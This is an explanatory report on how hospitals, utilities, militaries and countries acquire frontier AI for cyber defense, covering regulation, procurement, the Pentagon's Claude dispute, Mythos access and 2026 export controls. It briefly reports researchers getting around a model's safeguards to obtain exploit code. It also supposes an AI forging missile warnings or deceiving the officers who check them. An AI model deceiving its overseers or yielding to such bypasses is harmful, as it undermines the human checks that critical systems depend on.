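HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets a hospital send patient data to an AI vendor only after the vendor signs a contract, called a business associate agreement, that limits how it may use the data and makes it legally responsible for protecting them. Even a security tool can need such an agreement, because hospital network traffic can include patients' names and scans. No government office has to approve the agreement, so the delay depends on the two sides' lawyers. Some AI vendors sign these agreements only for certain business products, which may rule out the cheap version that a rural hospital could afford.

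Medical-device law is often less of an obstacle than hospitals suppose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't need to review a change that a manufacturer makes only to strengthen a device's security. Since 2023, makers of new connected devices have had to show the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws. But the manufacturer must still test that a patched device works, and the 2023 requirements don't apply to the many older devices already in hospitals.

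If a hospital installs a defensive AI tool on a medical scanner, the manufacturer has never tested that combination and may refuse to support it. Running the tool on a separate computer that monitors the scanner's network traffic leaves the scanner unchanged. Hospitals therefore have good reason to choose the separate computer, although a tool there can detect less of what happens inside the scanner.

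### The EU AI Act and safety components

The EU's AI Act sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. One high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure for danger is an example.

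Most security tools fall outside the act's high-risk category. The act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines make the same exclusion, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A tool that reads a utility's logs and warns staff about intruders should therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties.

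A security tool that can also shut down a pump is harder to classify. The amended EU AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers health, safety or property. An AI that wrongly disconnected a chlorine controller might meet that definition even if its maker sold it only for security. The preamble suggests it wouldn't, but the preamble isn't binding, so a cautious vendor may remove the automatic response from its European product.

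Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that would have classified AI security components in many connected devices as high-risk. Some of these components are probably no longer high-risk under the 2026 amendments, because a device that needs outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety no longer triggers that classification.

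The amendments also changed the dates:

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| AI in products that already need safety assessment, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

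Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. This lets utilities keep what they have but may discourage vendors from making major improvements to older products, which could trigger the full set of duties.

### Logs that may not leave the country

An intrusion detector needs network logs, which record which machines and users connected to what. These logs can contain personal data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that even a changing internet address can be personal data if whoever holds it has a legal way to identify the user. European organizations may send such data abroad only under certain conditions, such as an EU decision that the receiving country protects privacy well enough, or a contract with approved safeguards.

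Other countries have stricter rules, known as localization laws, on where organizations must keep data. Operators of critical infrastructure in China must store personal and "important" data there, and need a security assessment before sending it abroad. In 2022, India's cybersecurity agency ordered organizations to keep 180 days of logs in the country, but later explained that they could store the logs elsewhere if they could produce them on request. A small Indian utility without legal advice might read the order and reject a foreign tool it could lawfully use.

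A government may object to sending logs abroad even where the law allows it. A power company's logs can reveal which equipment it runs, which programs are out of date and when the control room is busy, all of which would help an attacker. Storing the logs in a local data center doesn't fully solve this if the provider is American, because the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, can require American companies to hand over data they control abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent.

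The alternative is for the organization to run the tool on local machines it controls. But developers of the most capable models seldom let customers host them, so the organization usually has to use an open-weight model or a weaker product. It also needs its own hardware and people to maintain it. And it loses some early warning, because a vendor that sees an attack on one customer can check the others for signs of it only if it can see their logs.

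Local hosting does have one security advantage, since the tool keeps working if a war, a sanctions dispute or a damaged cable cuts off the foreign provider. An organization can also compromise by replacing the names and addresses in its logs with codes before sending them to the provider. The provider can still look for unusual patterns, and local staff can match each warning to the real machine.

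### The case for caution

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of intrusion. The software checked for 21 pieces of information but received only 20, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and some American emergency call centers lost service. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

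The fault was an ordinary programming error, not a mistake by an AI, but AI security tools could fail in the same way. They need deep access to the systems they protect, they change often, and many organizations use the same product. A false alarm could also do harm, as in hospitals, if the tool is allowed to disconnect machines.

AI is also harder to test than most software. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and test results from one version may not hold for the next. Developers still lack complete technical standards for showing that a system is safe. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the delay in these standards as one reason the EU had to change its law. Agencies worried about misaligned AI also see a risk in giving a frontier model control over their networks.

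Still, a longer purchasing process would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike was an established supplier whose service had passed FedRAMP's review years before a routine update introduced the fault. Releasing the update to a few machines first would have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages. Caution seems to do more good after the purchase, through gradual rollouts and limits on what the tool may do without permission.

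### The cost of waiting

David Mussington, a former senior official at CISA, argues in SC Media's *The deferral trap* that organizations underestimate the risk of waiting to adopt AI. State-backed hackers are already inside American infrastructure networks, he writes, and AI is shortening the time needed to find and exploit flaws. Yet organizations weigh the risks of adopting AI as if conditions were stable and they could always adopt it later.

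He gives three reasons why delay does more harm the longer it lasts. Attackers adopt new tools without waiting for a procurement review, so the gap in capability widens. Staff learn to judge AI output mainly by using it, so an organization that waits for expertise before adopting AI may never acquire it. And organizations that don't adopt AI have less say over the standards others write. The last reason matters to a large power company but hardly to a village waterworks, which would have little influence either way.

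Simple arithmetic shows when more testing is worth its cost. Suppose an AI tool would stop an attack that has a 0.5% chance of happening each month and would cost a utility $2 million. Each month of delay then costs $10,000 on average, and six more months of testing cost $60,000. If a failure of the tool would cause a $1 million outage, the testing pays for itself only if it makes such a failure at least 6 percentage points less likely. Should the monthly chance of attack double, the testing has to achieve 12 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

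Mussington's argument is strongest for tools that only read and advise. A program that examines a copy of the utility's code can't stop the pumps, so six months of testing against outages would achieve almost nothing. The same testing could be worthwhile for a tool that can disconnect controllers. The calculation also leaves out failures that hit many utilities at once, as CrowdStrike's did, and leave neighbors unable to help one another. Regulators have reason to demand more testing of a widely used tool than any single customer would pay for.

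He proposes faster adoption with safeguards. People would have to approve consequential actions, and organizations could trace each conclusion to its evidence, keep sensitive data in systems they control and preserve independent records for auditors. These safeguards would take staff time that small organizations lack, so those with the most to gain from defensive AI may find the trap hardest to escape.

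### Faster approval and what it gave up

FedRAMP offers the best evidence that a government can speed up its reviews. GSA reports 114 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 by July, more than double the previous year's total. FedRAMP (2025) describes about five weeks as the typical time for its own review of authorizations that agencies have already prepared. GSA overstates the improvement when it says that the time for an authorization has fallen from over a year to about five weeks, because that figure leaves out the months of work before the review. FedRAMP reports in its end-of-year account that by September 2025 it had cleared its backlog and cut this final review to under 30 days.

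The larger reform, FedRAMP 20x, replaces a one-time assessment based mainly on paperwork with automated evidence about measurable results, known as Key Security Indicators, which vendors must keep up to date. Vendors also no longer need an agency to sponsor them, a requirement that had kept out companies without a government customer.

The government announced the new process in March 2025 but did not grant the first full certification, at the entry level, until August 2026. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first to pass the full requirements for common business services that autumn. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, were waiting for certification, but no product had yet been certified for the most sensitive systems under the new process.

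Agencies didn't have to wait for the final rules, because 26 companies, including OpenAI for ChatGPT, received limited pilot certifications in the meantime. The pilot required less assurance than the final rules do, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. FedRAMP's own *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes submissions to the first pilot as ranging from excellent to "terribly confusing." From January 2027, vendors must have every security indicator independently assessed each year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

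Fewer people may also be checking vendors' evidence. GovWhitePapers reports that FedRAMP lost 50 staff and about half its budget during the same period. Automation could make up for this when the evidence is a measurement, but less so when someone must judge whether the vendor measured the right thing.

However, the old paperwork, though long, gave less protection than it seemed to. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to send approved vendors an emergency warning from CISA, but many never received it because they had not monitored their inboxes (FedRAMP, 2026). It now tests whether vendors respond. The new rules also shorten the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Vendors get a faster initial review but closer supervision afterwards, which would suit defensive tools that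 change every few weeks.

Neither process establishes whether an AI security tool works. FedRAMP checks how well a vendor protects its cloud service and the government's data in it. An agency still has to run its own trial to learn how many flaws the tool misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

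## How fast do armed forces adopt AI?

Armed forces use AI for office work, cyber defense, intelligence analysis and weapons, and they can adopt it quickly for one purpose and be years behind in another. A chatbot that drafts travel orders can run on an unclassified network, and its mistakes usually do little harm. A tool that looks for intruders needs deep access to the network it protects. Analysts need a model that can read secret data, and a weapon has to work while an enemy jams its radio link. About half the staff of the US military have now tried its office chatbots, but this is weak evidence of how well AI protects the military's networks.

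### Money, permission and secrecy

The US Department of Defense starts planning its spending about two years before the money arrives, a process about half a year longer than the civilian budget calendar. For funds that become available in October 2028, the military services begin work around autumn 2026 and send their plans to the defense secretary's office in mid-2027. The president sends a budget to Congress early in 2028. Nobody planning in 2026 can know which AI models will be worth buying in 2028, so a program manager has to request money for a general purpose and choose the product later.

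The second delay is getting an authority to operate, which requires a senior official to accept the system's security risk. Under the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon adopted in 2014, staff rated a system by how much harm a breach would do, chose security controls to match, documented them and had them tested. The official then signed an approval that typically lasted up to three years. Officials and vendors commonly put the whole process at six months to more than a year. Another command could refuse to rely on the result and repeat much of the work.

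Secrecy is the third cause of delay. Unclassified, secret and top-secret work run on separate networks, and a vendor must install the model and get approval separately for each one, on hardware that only staff with the right clearance may touch. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, which has no connection to the internet. By then OpenAI had released newer models to the public.

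These delays can overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. They also differ across the four uses. An office chatbot needs approval for one unclassified network, but a tool for finding intruders on every military network needs approval at every classification level.

### Attempts to go faster

On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, announced that the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace the Risk Management Framework. The new process has five phases, from a system's design to its daily operation, and MeriTalk describes it as relying on automation and continuous monitoring. In principle, officials would watch live data about a system's security instead of having to depend on documents that go out of date after they sign them.

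Public evidence of faster approvals is hard to find. Less than four months after the announcement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still listed authorities to operate among the "blockers" to AI in his strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to accept one another's approvals more readily and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He drew on a 2025 spending law and a reserve of withheld funds to avoid waiting for the budget.

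Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. In the same memorandum he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This policy would shorten the diffusion lag partly by accepting a greater chance that a misaligned model gets onto military networks.

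The best test of the strategy so far is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would follow (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and in June Kelley and Konkel reported that it was expected in early July (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). The Pentagon had promised xAI's chatbot Grok for early 2026, according to a release that AI Spectrum India reprinted.

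| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok on GenAI.mil in early 2026 | Launched August 31, 2026 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in early July 2026 | Launched August 31, 2026 |
| Newest models within 30 days of public release | ChatGPT opened with GPT-5.4 Terra while users waited for GPT-5.6 Terra |

ChatGPT arrived 203 days after its announcement. Grok launched more than a year after the contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use*. Security testing took some of that time, but engineering and negotiations may have taken much of it too. The testing involves two defense agencies, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A source at OpenAI told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would come "soon." If the Pentagon can install new versions within weeks now that it has approved the service,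 the 30-day target may be more realistic for updates than for the first launch.

Pentagon staff took up chatbots quickly once they were available. Fortune (2026) reports that 80,000 of them used commercial AI tools in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, more than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's over 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, at least once. The Navy had helped by ordering its commands to move their generative AI work to the platform by April 30.

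It is less clear how much useful work armed forces do with AI. In one favorable example the Pentagon gave Congress, nine Army writers used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The comparison doesn't cover whether the order was as good as one written the traditional way, and the order was not used in combat.

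In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a private subscription to Anthropic's Claude. The official said GenAI.mil offered no way to connect the models to other software or to an inbox, or to build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks somewhat independently. Yet DefenseScoop (2026) had reported in April that Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform. Both accounts could be true if most of those agents were simple assistants confined to the website.

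The restrictions make sense for security. Military Times reports that Navy guidance bars staff from entering personal or health information, and that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon intends the GenAI.mil models for combat. But a defensive tool has to connect to other software to read network logs and repair code, so the success of an isolated chatbot is poor evidence that the Pentagon could approve such a tool equally fast.

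### How a contract dispute removed Claude

A military can also lose a model it already depends on. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho report that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first AI developer to put frontier models on classified US government networks. Government staff used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs and the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence.

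Hegseth's January strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline, it refused to drop those limits. He formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

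The declaration also prohibits contractors from using Claude in work covered by the ban. A defense company could therefore have to replace a model its own engineers chose, even if the Pentagon never bought it directly.

The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude even with a direct order from the defense secretary. On March 17 its chief AI officer said it would take over a month just to begin replacing Claude in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed terms for classified systems with eight other technology companies, so a lack of willing suppliers does not explain the delay after that date. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved.

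MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products only after a court ruling of September 25. This was roughly seven months after the order and past the deadline. Michael said Maven's users had moved "months ago," but people who had worked with the Pentagon told the BBC that Claude was in wide use until about a week before the announcement. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, said such models are not plug-and-play, according to the BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

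Staff who replace the model in a working system have to reconnect its data, rewrite its instructions and check that its answers are still reliable. For an intrusion detector, they would also have to find out which attacks the new model misses. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster, but he offered no test results and was defending his own department's decision.

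Two courts reached different results because they considered different laws. A California judge set aside one designation in August, finding that the government had acted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Under a 2018 procurement law, supply chain risk includes the risk that someone "manipulates" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The dissenting judge thought that "manipulates" covered only deceptive or subversive acts, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

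Anthropic told the court that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The court's majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. This reasoning applies to any closed model. A military that wants faster updates gives its supplier more chances to change how the model behaves. An open-weight model on the military's own hardware avoids that dependence, but someone still has to replace it when better models appear.

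The exclusion was still in force on November 20, 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

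It is unclear how much cyber defense the Pentagon has lost. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials cite Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, as an example of what could be lost through the exclusion. Michael had said in May that the government was handling Mythos separately because of its ability to find and patch flaws. When asked on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out war and supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That answer is narrower than the spokesperson's and does not rule out some use for defense. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

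### NATO, Britain, China and Mali

NATO offers clearer evidence that a military organization can use frontier models for cyber defense. OpenAI says it gives NATO's core institutions access to its cyber models through the alliance's communications agency, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That suggests heavy use, but tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads as well as writes, so an agent that rereads the same code 50 times counts it 50 times. OpenAI has not said how many flaws NATO found or repaired this way. The agency doesn't run the 32 members' national networks, so a small member's army could have no such tool.

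NATO has also been fairly quick to buy intelligence software. By its own account, it bought a version of Maven in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. Buying a system that the US military had already developed saved NATO years of engineering but tied it to an American supplier.

Britain has moved fastest with prototypes for targeting. In May 2025 the British Army tested ASGARD, a network that uses AI to help soldiers find and choose targets, during an exercise in Estonia. It had awarded the first contracts only about four months earlier. Equipping a whole force is much harder than running a trial with selected units, and the government gave itself until 2027 to build a wider network linking sensors and weapons across the services.

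Most public evidence of China's military use of AI comes from research papers, purchasing notices and official announcements. In 2024, researchers including some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science described an intelligence chatbot built on an early version of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model. In March 2025, a military hospital announced that it was using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to help plan treatment, about two months after the model's release. These cases suggest that open-weight models let Chinese institutions start quickly without a foreign supplier's permission. They don't establish how many combat units use AI or whether it works under attack. Nor do purchasing notices, which show only what an office wanted to buy.

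Mali's armed forces, which have far less money, received Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in December 2022, roughly six years after Turkey began using armed ones. This shows how quickly an advanced weapon can spread, but it is little evidence about autonomy, because the TB2 automates takeoff, landing and parts of its flight while its crew chooses the targets. A supplier can deliver a finished drone with training and spare parts, but a secure military network depends on the army's own staff, who have to keep an inventory of its machines and install patches every week. A poor state may therefore get capable weapons well before it can defend the computers it uses to command them.

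### How war shortened the wait in Ukraine

Ukraine's defense ministry had begun using facial recognition from the American company Clearview AI by March 12, 2022, 16 days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion, according to the company's chief executive. Clearview offered the service free over the internet, so the ministry didn't need a budget request or new equipment. In peacetime, a legal review of the privacy questions alone might have taken longer than 16 days.

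Formal approval sometimes came after use. Ukrainian forces were already using Delta, a digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers, when the government approved its deployment in February 2023. Early use also exposed users to attack. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta users false messages about security certificates to install malicious software.

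Engineers improved drones in much shorter cycles than ordinary weapons programs allow. Russian jamming often cut the radio link in the last part of an attack, so engineers added cameras and software that could lock onto a target the pilot had chosen and follow it without the link. Such drones were in combat by 2024. Units could report failures directly to small manufacturers, who could change the next batch, and volunteers paid for some of the equipment. Units could also accept losing some cheap drones to software faults, since losing the battle would be much worse.

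Little of this transfers directly to cyber defense. A unit can try a new drone on one mission and throw it away if it fails, but a faulty security tool can disable the network the whole army uses. OpenAI says Ukraine's digital ministry uses its Daybreak tools, but this work protects civilian infrastructure. Other countries also can't easily copy Ukraine's conditions. War made the danger of waiting obvious to Ukrainian officials, and foreign companies and governments gave them software and money that few armies receive in peacetime.

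### Why nuclear command changes slowly

Nuclear command systems carry attack warnings to national leaders and launch orders to the forces. They must work whenever a leader gives a valid order and never cause a launch without one. Engineers can't test a whole system under the conditions of a nuclear war or switch it off for a month to install something new, so they test each change at length and prefer parts whose faults they already know. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks, a format from the 1970s, in one of its nuclear communications systems until 2019.

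Governments are reluctant to let AI take part in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over those decisions. The agreement is a political statement with no inspections, and it doesn't rule out AI in early warning or intelligence.

Slow change gives armed forces some protection. Old equipment may have no network connection for malicious software to use, and an attacker on the internet, however capable, can't connect directly to an isolated computer. This is a rare case in which adopting AI long after attackers do need not leave a defender exposed.

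Isolated networks can still be attacked. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian site with no internet connection, and probably got in on removable drives. Attackers could also tamper with spare parts and software updates before contractors deliver them. Staff at an isolated site may be slower to notice an intrusion because no outside company monitors its traffic.

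The warning data are another weak point, because leaders act on them. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip, not a break-in, caused false reports of a Soviet missile attack on the United States, and bomber crews started their engines before officers recognized the error. An AI that could forge convincing warnings, or deceive the officers who check them, might cause a crisis without reaching the launch controls. As militaries replace old equipment with modern networks, they will need defensive AI for some systems that isolation used to protect.

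## Which countries can get and use frontier AI for defense?

American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, so defenders in other countries need a foreign company's permission to use them. In June 2026 those defenders learned that they may need a foreign government's permission as well. Even with access, a country gains little if it has nobody to check the flaws a model finds and get them repaired. Many poor countries lack both access and staff, and they were short of staff long before frontier AI existed.

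### The gap before frontier AI

The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is the broadest comparison of national cyber defenses. It scores 194 countries on their laws, technical bodies, national strategies, training and cooperation. The average score was 65.7 out of 100. Forty-six countries reached the top tier, which starts at 95, and 105 were in the third and fourth tiers, with scores from 20 up to 85.

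ITU gives each answer on a questionnaire a full point, half a point or nothing, then combines the answers using weights that experts suggested. One supporting document can be enough for full marks, so a national strategy that nobody follows can score as high as one that guides daily work. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) warns against concluding that a country with a high score is more secure.

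Low scores can also be misleading. Only 152 countries returned the questionnaire, so ITU's staff researched the other 42 and gave no credit where they found no evidence. The data are from 2023 and 2024. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) gives late 2027 as the tentative date for the next report, about a year and a half after the first organizations got Mythos Preview.

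A more concrete measure is whether a country has a national incident-response team, which receives reports of attacks and flaws, warns the organizations affected and helps coordinate repairs. ITU counted 139 countries with such a team and 55 without one. The share with a team was 89% among high-income countries, 70% among upper-middle-income, 67% among lower-middle-income and 46% among low-income countries. ITU doesn't grade the teams' quality, so a small team can count the same as a large one. Low-income countries are also less likely to have separate teams for sectors such as health or finance.

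If a government has no response team, it may be nobody's job to pass on reports of the flaws an AI tool finds in its websites. Researchers abroad who find such flaws have the same difficulty. Fewer than 0.7% of websites worldwide publish the standard contact file that tells outsiders where to report a flaw.

A protection can spread unevenly even when any provider may use it. One example is DNSSEC, a long-established technique that stops attackers from forging the answers when a computer looks up a website's address. Only 0.43% of African providers used it, compared with 11.28% in Europe. Adoption is low even in Europe, so many providers evidently think it isn't worth the trouble, but permissions are unlikely to explain the difference between the two regions.

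Data on staff and money are much weaker. Computer Weekly cites an estimate by ISC2, an association of security professionals, that the world needs another 4.8 million security workers, but a global total doesn't show where the shortage is worst. ITU says that many countries in the middle tiers lack staff, equipment and steady funding, but its index records only answers of yes, partly or no, so it can't measure how much they lack. Comparable figures for national spending on cyber defense are even harder to find.

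### Who was allowed to use Mythos

The launch partners Anthropic named for Mythos Preview in April 2026 are all headquartered in the United States. They include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not name the roughly 40 other organizations that got access at the same time.

On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That brought the total to about 200, the figure Fortune (2026) also gives for early June.

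Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats 14 names that one unnamed person gave the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The Free Press Journal credits several of these names to Anthropic's announcement, but the announcement contains none of them. If Anthropic's count is right, the list is missing at least two countries, which could be the United States and Britain.

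None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one in South Asia. All are on good terms with the US government.

The list understates how many countries benefit, because most of the new partners supply infrastructure or software to others. Anthropic estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank in Lima or Nairobi that uses a partner's software gets the security fixes when the partner updates it. But a partner has little reason to scan a tax portal that a local contractor wrote for one government, so the portal's flaws remain until someone with a good enough model looks for them.

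Anthropic says it is keeping the group small because nobody has yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, and warned that some might be released without protections against misuse. By that forecast, countries outside the program have until some time between December 2026 and June 2027 before attackers can easily get comparable tools. The company also thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need the best cyber tools, so the 200 partners are at most 0.2% of that number.

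### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could not block only foreign users. Its other models remained available.

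The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, and that more than 100 security researchers objected to the ban because it hampered defensive work.

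The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On June 30 it dropped the license requirement, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic was still working out with the government when the foreign Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 back. A short July 1 update lists access to both models as restored but doesn't specify whether that included the foreign partners.

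The direct damage was probably small, since defenders could use an older model for 18 days, but the precedent is more serious. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft released without peer review, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that this was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips or copies of a model's parameters, and American law had not generally treated a foreigner's use of an online service as an export.

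The order also followed no published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. An earlier American rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May, had at least sorted countries into tiers and given 18 close allies preferential treatment. In June 2026 a hospital in an allied country could not know in advance that it would lose the model, and its contract usually gave it no claim afterwards. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

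The US Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Europe, Ukraine and the countries nobody named

The European Union is rich, allied with the United States and able to regulate AI companies, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In spring 2026 the European Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered its own cyber model to the Commission, European governments and companies. A Commission spokesman quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,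 said the EU would make sure it got Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers over AI companies began in August.

Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing at the end of May (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). They then had to agree on how the agency would use the Mythos model securely (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). ENISA began testing about three months after it got permission, but did not get the latest version, 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

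That puts ENISA's first tests around five months after the American launch partners' tests, and more than half of the delay came after Anthropic had agreed. A ministry with fewer lawyers and engineers would probably need longer. ENISA advises the member states but doesn't run their networks, so its tests don't directly protect any power stations.

Ukraine isn't among the 14 reported Glasswing countries, but its digital ministry has OpenAI's Daybreak tools. A government at war has strong backers and a good claim to priority, and a company that helps it gains useful experience and publicity.

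| Defender | Known access to restricted cyber models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Commission | OpenAI's cyber model from spring |
| ENISA | Offer of Mythos in late May, first tests about three months later |
| Ukraine's digital ministry | OpenAI's Daybreak tools |
| India | At least one organization in Glasswing, according to press reports |
| Rest of South Asia, Africa and Latin America | No country on the reported Glasswing list |

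Some people in these regions may have access despite the blank in the last row. The reported list is incomplete, a multinational partner may employ people there, and OpenAI has promised to approve every verified government body for its basic defensive tier. If that promise covers governments everywhere, it will matter more to them than Glasswing does.

These governments have good reason to want the tools. In 2022, Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack, before AI could do much of an attacker's work.

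Anyone in these countries can pay for Fable 5, the newest public model, but its safeguards are strictest on security work. It blocks many security questions and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and the new filter it added to get the export controls lifted stops more of them. A response team in Accra or Dhaka can therefore use Fable 5 to draft its reports but may get Opus 4.8 when it looks for flaws.

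### Open-weight models as a way around permission

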